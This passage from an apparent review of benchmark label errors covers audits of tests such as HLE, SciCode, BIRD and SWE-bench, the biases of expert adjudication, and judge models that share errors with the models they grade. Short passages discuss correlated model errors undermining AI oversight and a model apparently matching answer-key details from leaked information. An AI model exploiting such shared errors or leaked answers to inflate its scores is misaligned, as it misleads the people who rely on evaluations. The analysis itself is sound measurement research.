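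Still, the result is evidence that the models and the test labels share errors. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models learn the labels' systematic mistakes more closely and so score higher on a test with the same mistakes. ImageNet had too few mislabeled photographs to change the models' overall ranking, but the researchers estimate that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 if the share of such photographs rose from 2.9 to 9 percent.

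### Audits of current benchmarks

Recent tests have harder questions and often more errors. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 questions written by experts in many fields. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse audited HLE's chemistry and biology answers and judged about 30 percent likely to be wrong, according to *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026). For that paper, physicists examined six physics tests, including HLE's physics questions. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*.

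*SciCode-Verified* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) audited a test of scientific programming. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) audited tests in which a system turns a question in ordinary language into a database query.

| Test | Reviewed | Flawed | Effect of correction on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE (Zhai and colleagues) | 2,500 questions | 1,143 repaired, 689 unresolved | Up 7 to 10 points on average |
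| HLE physics (Ansari and colleagues) | 98 of 202 questions | 86 | GPT-5.6 Sol: from 47.3% to 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark, on the physics of materials (Ansari and colleagues) | 50 questions | 30 | GPT-5.6 Sol: from 61.0% to 87.2% |
| SciCode (Hu and colleagues) | 65 problems | At least 58 reject some correct solutions | Twelve models: from 9–27% to 69–92% |
| BIRD, database queries (Jin and colleagues) | 100 questions | 48 | Sixteen systems: from 7% lower to 31% higher, in relative terms |

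Some questions are flawed even though their gold answers aren't wrong. One physics question doesn't specify which of two common conventions to use for an energy, and the two give answers that differ by a factor of four. A SciCode problem accepted only one of two valid ways to finish a matrix calculation. Of the 192 SciCode defects that rejected correct solutions, 150 took specialist knowledge to recognise.

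Grading programs also make mistakes. On the PHYBench test, GPT-5.6 Sol was marked wrong on every attempt at 56 questions, and reviewers found that 40 of these failures were grading errors. In one, the grader rejected P/(3√6) because the answer key had the equivalent expression √6P/18. Before the audit, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 26.5 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46.5 percent. Afterwards, both scored about 90 percent. The grading errors had lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score more than Gemini's, so they widened the gap between the models rather than compressing it.

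The gain on HLE physics probably overstates the effect of bad labels. Ansari and colleagues reviewed only the 98 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt, then dropped 86 of them. The model had already answered 104 of the remaining 116 questions correctly at least once. Dropping questions that a model failed raises its score even if the questions were sound. Ansari and colleagues do note that the model often gave a correct solution to a question with a faulty answer key. Their result for CMT-Benchmark is better evidence, because experts examined all 50 questions and repaired 29 of the 30 flawed ones.

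Reviewing only disagreements also misses the mistakes that a model shares with the gold labels. In the earlier example, the 90 percent model with independent errors disagrees with the gold labels on 18 of 100 questions. Reviewing these would fix nine of the ten wrong labels and leave the one that the model also got wrong, so the model would then score 91 percent. But the model that makes exactly the same errors as the gold labels would still score 100 percent, because it has no disagreements to review. Medical researchers call a similar procedure discrepancy analysis, and Umemneku Chikere and colleagues say that it is typically not recommended because its estimates are biased.

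### How far rankings move

Correction changed some rankings much more than others. On SciCode, the model Seed 2.1 Pro fell from first to sixth, but it had led by only one problem out of 64, and most of the scores come from a single run, so chance could explain much of the fall. The gap between the best and worst models grew from 17 to 23 points on whole problems, as the formula for independent errors would suggest. On the smaller steps within each problem, the gap stayed at about 15 points.

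*From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical exam questions, is a counterexample. Claude Opus 5.5 examined 612 answers in the answer key, mostly to questions that models had missed or disagreed about. A second review upheld 125 of its objections. Removing those questions raised the scores of all twelve models by 2 to 3 points but didn't change their order, except to separate two that had been tied.

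The database test changed the most. Jin and colleagues corrected a random sample of 100 questions and rescored 16 systems. CHESS's score rose from 62 to 81 percent, which moved it from seventh to a tie for first, while the previous leader fell to seventh. The old and new rankings had a correlation of only 0.32. Before correction, the sample ranked the systems much as the full test did, with a correlation of 0.85, so the choice of questions did not cause the change. But the experts revised the questions and queries until they reached consensus with an AI reviewer, so the corrected set may favour systems that interpret questions as that reviewer does.

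Some of the changes came from several queries in which the annotators had left out the keyword DISTINCT and so counted the same item more than once. CHESS lost marks on five questions for correctly including it. Another system, SFT CodeS-15B, had earned marks on two questions by making the same mistake as the annotators, and lost them after the correction.

In programming tests, the gold label is usually a set of automatic checks that a solution must pass. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 of the test's 500 tasks, chosen because a model often failed them, and found material flaws in 59.4 percent of those 138. One task's checks require a function name that isn't in the task description.

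GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the reviewers considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning referred to the software's release notes, which describe a feature that the checks required but the task did not mention. A model that has seen information about the original solution can match arbitrary details of the answer key that an equally skilled programmer would have no reason to guess.

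OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30 percent of the test's 731 tasks were also broken. Some checks let incomplete solutions pass, so correcting them would lower scores.

### How much labels vary by item, annotator and occasion

Audits count wrong labels, but they don't measure what causes annotators' labels to vary. Chew and colleagues, whose division of error into item, annotator and occasion appeared earlier, turn it into a statistical model:

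label = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

Here μ_j is the true value for item j, β_j is the error that the item causes in everyone, ρ_i is the effect of annotator i's lasting habits, and σ_ijt is that annotator's momentary error on occasion t. Most labels are categories, so the model treats the sum as a tendency to label correctly and converts it into a probability. A regression then estimates how much each source of error varies.

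Chew and colleagues applied this to the 500 sentence pairs described earlier. The four annotators had also explained their labels, and two months later they judged whether the labels and explanations, including their own, made sense. These judgments allowed two definitions of error. The table gives the standard deviation of each source in log-odds.

| Definition of error | Items | Annotators | Occasions |
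|---|---|---|---|
| The label differs from the consensus | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| The annotator later rejects their own label | 0.05 | 1.19 | Not estimated |

By the first definition, an item one standard deviation harder than average has about twice the odds of a wrong label (e^0.74 ≈ 2.1). By the second, the item hardly affects the odds, and an annotator one standard deviation above average has about 3.3 times the odds of rejecting their own label. Ambiguous items had much higher odds of error by the first definition but about a third lower odds by the second, because annotators disagreed with the consensus on these items but later stood by their choices.

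To allow for this, Chew and colleagues add a term, δ_ij, for annotator i's own stable interpretation of item j. They also found that some pairs of annotators accepted each other's labels more readily than other pairs did, even after accounting for how strict each person was. They conclude that individual interpretations describe this dataset better than a single truth does. The evidence is limited because, with only four annotators, one or two unusual people could produce large differences. Chew and colleagues also acknowledge that two people may agree because they use the same faulty shortcut.

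Like Dawid and Skene's procedure, the framework cannot recover a shared error from the labels alone, because raising every μ_j and lowering every β_j by the same amount would leave the labels unchanged.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently a procedure gives the same result, and validity is how well that result reflects the intended target. Agreement between annotators measures reliability. It is evidence of validity only if the annotators are unlikely to make the same mistakes.

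Suppose the intended target accounts for 60 percent of the variation in individual labels, error shared by all annotators for 20 percent, and noise specific to each annotator for 20 percent, and the three are uncorrelated. Agreement between annotators would then give a reliability of 80 percent, because it reflects the shared error as well as the target. A single label's correlation with the target would be √0.6, or about 0.77. Averaging the labels of many annotators would bring the reliability close to 100 percent, but would raise the correlation with the target only to about √(60/80), or 0.87, because the shared error would remain.

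Northcutt and colleagues found that some corrected labels were wrong even when all five crowdworkers had agreed on them. For the BIRD database test, two annotators worked independently, and an expert then reviewed their work. Jin and colleagues still found errors in 263 of the 498 questions in one part of the test.

One of those questions asks which special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 to 12. A note supplied with the question defines this as "K-12", and the official query uses the K-12 enrolment figures, which include kindergarten. Annotators who followed the note would agree perfectly, but they would all count the kindergarten pupils.

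## Expert adjudication of disagreements between models and annotators

When a model and an annotator label the same item differently, researchers can ask experts to decide which label is right, a process called adjudication. This can provide good evidence that a model has corrected human errors, but the result depends heavily on how the researchers choose the items and what the experts know about the labels.

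### How an adjudication works

If there are too many disagreements to review, researchers should draw a random sample, because hand-picked cases can favour one side. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), which presents an index of occupations' exposure to AI, describes reviews with this weakness. Three language models and four people ruled on tasks where the index's label differed from another label. The researchers had favoured tasks that looked easy to judge and cases where their own label had a visible advantage. They acknowledge that any preference for their labels is favourable "by construction" and cannot be generalised to all disagreements.

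The experts should not know which label came from the model. In those reviews, the two labels appeared in random order with no sign of their source. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes a stricter design for improving a codebook, the written instructions that define each label. Experts label statements on which several models disagree, without seeing any model's prediction, so the predictions can't influence them. They can choose any label in the codebook, including one that no model predicted.

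Several experts then label each item independently, so that researchers can measure how often they agree, and afterwards they discuss the items on which they differ. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), an early study of diabetic retinopathy, used both steps. Three retina specialists graded 1,958 photographs for this eye disease on a five-step scale, then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus. Each specialist had initially detected between 74 and 82 percent of the cases that the consensus graded as moderate or worse. Their majority vote had detected 88 percent, and the discussion identified the other 12 percent.

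Some disagreements came from simple mistakes, such as taking a speck of dust on the lens for a sign of disease. Others came from ambiguities in the official scale. For example, the specialists weren't sure whether a photograph with many haemorrhages was moderate or severe, and they settled such cases by agreeing on more precise definitions. The consensus on these photographs therefore depends partly on the panel's new definitions, and another panel might have chosen different ones.

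The better labels made improvements in the model easier to see. Krause and colleagues trained a model to grade the photographs and tested whether sharper images helped. With majority-vote gold labels, sharper images improved the detection of mild or worse disease by less than 1 percent. With consensus gold labels, they raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984. Removing random errors from gold labels should have this effect.

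The final model agreed with the consensus about as well as individual doctors did. Its kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.84, compared with 0.80 to 0.84 for three ophthalmologists and 0.82 to 0.91 for the specialists. The specialists had an advantage because they had made the consensus. They discussed only their disagreements, so any mistake that all three specialists made on a photograph stayed in the consensus. But the model's answers did not affect which photographs were discussed, so the model could not benefit from a selective review of its mistakes.

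Experts also need a way to record that an item has no settled answer, either because the instructions don't cover it or because the text supports two readings. If they have to pick a side, some of their verdicts will be little better than guesses. For researchers who want to know how common a category is, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, propose counting all the ambiguous texts as "no", then all of them as "yes", and reporting the range.

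Suppose experts review 80 items on which a model and an annotator disagree. They side with the model on 35 and the annotator on 20, and find that the other 25 have no settled answer. The model leads by 15 on the settled items, but counting all 25 unsettled items for the annotator would put it 10 behind, and counting them all for the model would put it 40 ahead. The verdicts therefore don't establish which of the two is more accurate.

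### What happens when experts see only the disagreements

Suppose a model and an annotator each label 1,000 yes/no items, and each labels 900 correctly. They disagree on 80 items, and experts who make no mistakes review only those 80.

| | Items | Model's true result | Model's result after the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 860 | Right | Right |
| Both wrong | 60 | Wrong | Counted as right |
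| Only the model right | 40 | Right | Right |
| Only the annotator right | 40 | Wrong | Wrong |
| Model's accuracy | 1,000 | 90% | 96% |

The experts decide every disputed item correctly, but they never see the 60 items on which the model and the annotator make the same mistake, because the two labels agree. Those items are counted as correct, so the model and the annotator each have a reported accuracy of (860 + 60 + 40) / 1,000, or 96 percent.

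In general, this kind of review overstates the accuracy of both the model and the annotator by the share of items that both get wrong, so the difference between their accuracies is still correct. If the experts are reliable, the review can therefore establish whether the model is more accurate than the annotator, but not how accurate either one is.

Reviewing only the disputed items also exaggerates relative improvements. If the model were right on 50 of the 80 disputed items, its true accuracy would be 91 percent and the annotator's 89 percent, so the model would make 18 percent fewer mistakes. The review would report 97 and 95 percent, which looks like 40 percent fewer mistakes.

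The distortion grows with the number of errors the model shares with the annotators, so the reported accuracy is least reliable when the model has learned their misconceptions. Similarly, when Northcutt and colleagues relabelled ImageNet, they missed many bad labels because they checked only photographs that a program had flagged.

The same bias affects discrepancy analysis (also called discrepant analysis) in medicine, where researchers use a third test only on samples where a new test and an imperfect older one disagree. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues describe modified versions that also retest some samples on which the tests agreed, but they say it is not yet known whether this removes enough of the bias.

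### Reviewing only the model's apparent mistakes

Benchmark researchers often treat the original labels as correct and have experts review only the items where the model disagrees with them. In the example, the model matches the annotator on 920 of 1,000 items, so its initial score is 92 percent. The review can change an answer's mark from incorrect to correct but never from correct to incorrect, so the score cannot fall.

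The model's score rises to 96 percent with perfect experts, and would rise to about the same level if the experts tossed a coin for each disputed item. Correcting all 1,000 labels would lower it to 90 percent. A higher score after a review of only the disputed items is therefore not evidence that the model was right. The share of disputes that the experts decided in the model's favour is more useful, and here it is 50 percent.

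Ansari and colleagues used one-sided review for HLE physics and three of their five other physics tests. Across all six tests, they attributed 19 of 308 apparent errors to the model, 194 to the questions or answer keys, and 95 to the grading.

Their scores for three models suggest how much the choice of questions mattered. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained.

| Test | Questions experts examined | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
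|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | Failed by GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.7 | 48.1 | 43.4 |
| PRISM-Physics | Failed by GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.6 | 77.3 | 76.6 |
| UGPhysics | Failed by GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.1 | 9.6 | 4.4 |
| HLE physics | Failed by GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.4 | 28.6 | 23.9 |
| CMT-Benchmark | All | 26.2 | 31.7 | 27.6 |

GPT-5.6 Sol gained the most on three of the four tests where its own failures determined what the experts examined, and the least on the test where they examined everything. One-sided review would produce this pattern, but there are other explanations. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest starting score on CMT-Benchmark, so it had less room to improve, and the original PHYBench grader had rejected an unusually large number of its correct answers.

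The HLE questions allow a fairer comparison because GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 started within half a point of each other. GPT-5.6 Sol gained about 3 points more, so the selection probably had little effect on their ranking. The selection could still have inflated both scores if the two models tend to fail the same questions.

### When adjudicators see the model's reasons

In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) studied two sets of news summaries. The original labels recorded whether each summary was faithful to its article or contained a hallucination, meaning something the article didn't support. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the same summaries, giving a reason for each label and quoting any unsupported words they found.

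Two of the researchers, neither of whom had worked on hallucination before, then reviewed summaries on which the original label and the two models did not all agree. They reviewed all 41 such cases among the 235 summaries in the first set, and 100 of the 242 among the 1,600 in the second. They worked separately at first, but each could see the original label, both models' labels and the models' reasons. If they still disagreed after a discussion, the final label was the majority vote among their own two labels, the original label and the two models' labels. So when the two reviewers were split and the models agreed with each other, the models' own votes decided whether their label was counted as correct.

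On the first set, the review raised Gemini's accuracy from 87.7 to 96.2 percent and GPT's from 86.0 to 90.2 percent. Deciding each of the 41 disputed summaries by coin toss would have given both models about 91.3 percent on average, so GPT's improvement isn't evidence that it was right in the disputes. The final label matched Gemini's on 32 of the 41 summaries, which is better than chance.

The reviewers' verdicts also depended on which way a model disagreed with the original label. Across both sets, when one or both models flagged a hallucination in a summary originally labeled faithful, the reviewers agreed in 72 of 78 cases. When one or both models classified a summary as faithful, contrary to its original label, the reviewers agreed in only 28 of 63 cases.

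Models may be good at finding small unsupported details that annotators overlook. But the models' hallucination reports included quoted words and an argument, which could persuade a reviewer even when the problem was trivial or imaginary. Atasoy and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the models' reasons could influence the verdicts. They could have measured this effect by hiding the reasons from some reviewers.

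The reviewers also applied their own definitions of hallucination. The original labels for the second set followed a fixed rule that counted a summary as faithful only if all three expert annotators gave it full marks for consistency. Some of the changed labels may therefore reflect a new standard rather than a corrected mistake. If so, the models' higher scores mean that they agreed more closely with the reviewers' definitions, which may not be what the people who commissioned the labels intended.

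### Model answers that exposed errors in experts' solutions

Selective review does less harm when two wrong answers are unlikely to match. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, collected from specialists. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. The researchers asked for numerical answers that AI agents could not easily guess.

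The graders at first marked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrong on several problems. When they consulted the specialists, they learned that the specialists' own solutions contained subtle errors. Once the specialists fixed these errors, Astra's answer proved correct in every case. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

Here, too, disagreements prompted the review. But independent mistakes in a long calculation almost never produce the same number, so Astra and the specialist probably gave the same wrong answer on very few problems. The main exceptions would be problems where both relied on the same flawed source, or where the specialist had used an AI tool to solve the problem, as some specialists did.

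The verdicts are also stronger evidence than a preference between two labels, because a specialist who concedes an error in a derivation can point to the faulty step, and other physicists can check it. Such concessions are good evidence that a model can be more accurate than an expert's answer key.

Some of the answer key still depended on judgement. After the final runs, the researchers found that two problems did not fully specify their conventions, and they accepted the ones the agents had chosen. The one problem Astra failed was to find an equation that produces a given curve. The researchers say its solution involves some play on the wording of the question, and none of the five agents they tested solved it. The researchers kept it in the test because research sometimes requires working with imprecise information.

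### Retesting without reclassifying

*Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* (Tai, Chung and colleagues, October 2026) handled disputed results more cautiously. It compared a new test for 22 viruses and bacteria with an established one on 1,482 nasal swabs. Different laboratories ran the two tests without seeing each other's results. When the two results differed, an independent laboratory ran a third test without knowing either.

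Tai and colleagues reported the third test's results but did not reclassify any sample. Because they had run it only on disputed samples, they did not treat it as a reference standard or use it to decide which of the other tests was wrong. The disputed samples had also been stored longer by the time they were retested, so a different result could reflect a change in the sample.

The researchers reported how often the new test agreed with the established one, and did not present this as its accuracy. For negative results, agreement was at least 99.6 percent for every virus and bacterium. The new test's manufacturer funded the study, and reclassifying the disputed samples could only have improved the test's figures. Researchers who review a benchmark could do the same by publishing the original score next to the number of disputes decided each way.

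### When experts disagree with each other

An expert's verdict on a disputed label is useful only if other experts would usually reach the same one. Nakamura and colleagues tested whether experts agree, using texts from two political science studies, one on climate security and one on fiscal policy. They recruited five specialists with doctorates, two for the first study and three for the second. The specialists independently labeled 20 texts per study: the 10 on which 13 language models agreed most and the 10 on which they agreed least. The labels were yes or no, so two people guessing at random would agree about half the time.

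| Pair | Texts on which models agreed most | Texts on which models agreed least |
|---|---|---|
| Two specialists | 93% | 60% |
| Two doctoral students in political science | 93% | 60% |
| Two models | 99% | 57% |
| A specialist and a model | 90% | 56% |
| Two crowdworkers | 60% | 66% |

The specialists agreed with each other no more often than the doctoral students did. On the texts the models disagreed on, one specialist's verdict poorly predicted another's, so if researchers had asked only one specialist to settle these disagreements, much of the result would have depended on which one they asked. The evidence comes from a small number of people and texts, and the researchers chose the texts from the two extremes, so the contrast would be weaker in an ordinary sample.

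For a third study, Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, and three coders relabelled the same texts. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Part of the increase may be because the coders were the researchers, who had already seen the texts and had written the new rules. But most of the recent models also agreed more with the coders under the new rules, which suggests that many of the earlier disagreements came from the instructions and not from careless labelling.

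Such rules are harder to write when the question is which of two ideas is better. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to judge 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements within each pair and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues tested the resulting preferences by comparing each researcher's with those of the two people in the other pair.

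Researchers from different pairs preferred the same proposal 53 percent of the time before the discussions, barely better than chance, and 49 percent of the time afterwards. Discussion therefore didn't bring the two pairs closer together overall, even if it helped the members of each pair agree. Agreement was clearly better than chance, at 68 percent, only for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after the discussion. These made up less than a fifth of the comparisons.

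The final test uses only confident preferences where the researcher's scores for the two proposals differed by at least 2 points. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with the labels on its 92 pairs of proposals 77 percent of the time. A stricter method, which counts only cases where another researcher had scored both proposals, gives 83 percent but covers just 50 of the pairs. Most of the improvement from 53 percent comes from dropping contested comparisons, so the test provides little evidence of how well anyone would judge the rest.

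Recordings of the discussions help explain why the researchers disagreed. In 32 percent of cases, someone had misread the proposal, found it confusing or didn't know about earlier work. More careful reading and preparation could resolve many of these disagreements. In another 23 percent, the researchers had different expectations about things only experiments could settle, such as how well a technique would work. In 21 percent, they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently, so there may have been no right answer for an expert to find.

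The best model in the original study, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels on 60 percent of the pairs. A future model that scored above 77 percent would not necessarily have better judgement than the researchers. Suppose that every pair has a right answer, and that all the researchers are equally accurate and make independent mistakes. They would agree 77 percent of the time if each were right about 87 percent of the time:

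0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 0.77

A perfect judge would then match the labels on only about 87 percent of the pairs. A model that scored 80 percent could be more accurate than the researchers, or less accurate but share some of their mistakes. A model that scored 95 percent would have to reproduce many of those mistakes.

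## Evaluations in which the judge shares the model's errors

Expert review is slow and expensive, so developers often use a judge model instead. The evaluation is circular if the score depends on a source that also shaped the training labels, such as a single model, a dataset, or the web text most language models train on. A student can then score well by repeating the source's errors, as it can when it shares errors with the gold labels. Some overlap is almost unavoidable, so the important questions are how much it affects the scores and which system it favours.

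### Judges that favour their own or related outputs

Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to rate its own outputs above equally good ones from elsewhere. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found it in leading models, and more strongly in models that were better at recognising their own writing.

Later studies found other causes for much of the apparent bias. A judge may prefer its own answer because that answer is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers and found that this explained much of the self-preference of stronger models. Harmful self-preference, where a judge prefers its own wrong answer, remained mainly on tasks the judge did badly.

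A judge that cannot solve a problem may also fail to recognise the right answer, whoever wrote the wrong one. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) measured how often a judge chose its own wrong answer over a right one, then repeated the test with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4 percent of the measured self-preference remained after they subtracted the rate for the other model's answers. On one set of exam questions, a small Llama 3.1 judge gave its own wrong answers a 35.5 percent chance of winning, 0.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. The largest Qwen2.5 judge gave its own wrong answers a 62 percent chance, 19.3 points more than it gave other models', though this figure comes from only 50 questions.

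For open-ended tasks such as translation, Roytburg and colleagues treated other models' preferences as the right answers, so they could have missed errors that all the models share. Their baseline separates favouritism from poor judgement, but poor judgement still does harm, because a judge that accepts wrong answers from any system helps whichever system gives more of them.

Hiding the author's identity removes part of the problem. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models judge sets of story constraints picked from a shared list, so there was no writing style to recognise. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know who had made each selection. Judges gave a selection a higher score when a label attributed it to them, even if the label was false.

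However, a student model can pick up a judge's preferred style from its training data, and hiding the models' names does not remove that style. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, call the resulting bias "preference leakage". They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a copy of a small student model on each set of answers. The same three models then judged the students against each other.

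To measure the leakage between two of these models, Li and colleagues compare the win rates that each student gets from its own teacher and from the other teacher:

excess = (win rate from own teacher − average of the two win rates) / average of the two win rates

The preference leakage score averages this excess over the two students. If each student wins 60 percent of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40 percent when the other teacher does, the score is (60 − 50) / 50, or 20 percent.

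With GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers and Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6 percent. It fell as the link between the judge and the model that wrote the training data became weaker:

| Who wrote the training data | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3–22.3% |
| A model from the same series as the judge | 8.9% |
| A model from the same maker but another series | 2.8% |

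The score between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 was about zero. Two judges with the same bias would also score zero, so this doesn't show that the judges were unbiased.

All the students in the table learned from whole answers. When Li and colleagues instead trained students on the teachers' preferences between pairs of replies, which is closer to the experiments with filtered labels, the score was 5.2 percent. Choices between two replies convey less of the teacher's style than full answers do.

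The judges could not reliably identify their own students' replies, but a small classifier told the three students apart 82 percent of the time. Rewriting the replies to remove stylistic features cut one leakage score from 17.5 to 9.0 percent. The bias was smallest on mathematical questions, which have a definite answer to check.

### Errors that models from different makers share

Using a judge from another company reduces preference leakage, but models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. The more accurate the two models were, the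 more often their wrong answers matched, even if they came from different companies.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure such similarity with a formula that allows for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models would agree if they had the same accuracies but made independent mistakes. Two models that are right on 80 percent of four-option questions would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2/3, or 65.3 percent. If they actually agree on 75 percent, their similarity is 0.28. (The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option.)

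Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark written answers from 39 models without an answer key. Models more similar to the judge tended to get higher scores, with an average correlation of 0.84. Controlling for the models' accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. A large Qwen2.5 judge marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a large Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model scored 51 percent and the Qwen model 41 percent.

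When Goel and colleagues repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with 12 pairs of models, students gained less from supervisors whose mistakes were similar to their own. If one model both supplies the labels and judges the result, its similarity to the student may therefore reduce the real improvement while raising the measured score.

Adding more judges helps less than the number of votes suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of replies from RewardBench. Each judge matched 91 to 93 percent of the reference labels, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The standard formula for the effective number of independent judges, where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation, gives:

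n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

By the same formula, a panel of ten weaker judges was equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar loss and finds that the best single judge did better than the panel.

Part of the correlation may come from mistakes in the reference labels, because judges that correctly reject a wrong label all appear to make the same error. Suppose 4 percent of the labels are wrong, and each judge independently misjudges 4 percent of pairs. Each judge would then match about 92 percent of the labels, and the judges' apparent errors would have a correlation of 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly reversing up to 10 percent of the labels hardly changed the correlation among the ten weaker judges. But those judges were wrong on more than a third of pairs, so wrong labels accounted for much less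 of their apparent error.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has the same difficulty with a different kind of evidence. Two kinds of judge agreed with each other more than with the human labels, but the data could not show whether the judges shared errors or the human raters followed unwritten conventions.

Human ratings of the same material can reveal a shared bias that a panel of judge models misses. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), judge models' ratings of other models' behavior matched those models' self-descriptions, but human ratings of the same samples did not. Adding more judge models would only have made the self-descriptions look better supported.

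### Gold labels that a model helped to make

Labels can carry a model's errors even when people have approved them. This can happen when a model helps check the answer key, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did for school mathematics in the tests of Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). More commonly, a model suggests labels and people correct them.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested values for companies' greenhouse gas emissions, which they could check against tables from company reports. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they rejected a suggestion accepted more wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect.

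Beck and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people's errors were more systematic when they reviewed suggested labels than when they labelled from scratch. Because the reviewers all see the same suggestions, errors that would otherwise vary between annotators become shared, and agreement between the reviewers overstates the quality of the labels.

Suppose a model suggests yes/no labels for 100 items and gets 90 right. Reviewers fix six of its ten mistakes and add none of their own, so the gold labels are 96 percent accurate. Tested against these labels, the first model scores 94 percent. A better model, with 93 percent accuracy and independent errors, scores only about 90 percent.

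Annotators may also consult a model without telling anyone. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which 33 to 46 percent of crowdworkers used language models for writing tasks. The share may be lower for labelling, where a click is often quicker than asking a model. To detect this, Shvets suggests looking for labels that are unusually stable when the same annotator repeats the task. An expert divided three Sumerian myths into episodes several times and put the divisions in similar places but often changed the labels. Language models' labels changed less. This is too little evidence for a reliable test, because it comes from one person and because that person repeated the task over weeks or months, while the models repeated it almost immediately.

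### Reward models as the standard for human labels

Researchers can also use models to decide which human labels are wrong. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) compared the labels in Anthropic's HH preference data with the scores of eight "gold" reward models. For just over 25 percent of the pairs, at most three of the eight models agreed with the human label, and for 7 percent none did.

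The eight votes are weaker evidence than eight independent votes would be, because the reward models had overlapping training data. At least four had trained partly on HH, and at least four partly on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated preferences. Training on HH would normally make a reward model more likely to agree with HH labels, so a unanimous rejection is some evidence that a label was careless. But it could also mean that the annotator applied a standard the reward models had not learned.

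Yeh and colleagues had three people re-label a sample of 160 pairs. The more reward models had rejected a label, the more often they rejected it too. Some labels were plainly wrong. In one pair, the original annotator had preferred a reply telling a user to ask their dog what it wanted for Christmas over one suggesting a dog bed and toys. In other pairs, both replies were harmful or irrelevant, so neither choice was right. The re-labeling partly confirmed the reward models' rejections, most clearly for the labels that all eight rejected.

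The researchers then cleaned the data by reversing the labels that all eight models had rejected and removing pairs about harmlessness for which only one to three models agreed with the label. With GPT-4o as the judge, a chatbot trained on the cleaned data won or tied against one trained on the original data on 77 of 100 prompts. This figure is hard to interpret because it combines wins with ties, and two identical chatbots would also tie often.

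The chatbot trained on cleaned data reportedly predicted 83 percent of preferences correctly, compared with 72 percent for the other chatbot. But the first was tested on a set that the same eight reward models had cleaned, while the second was tested on the original set.

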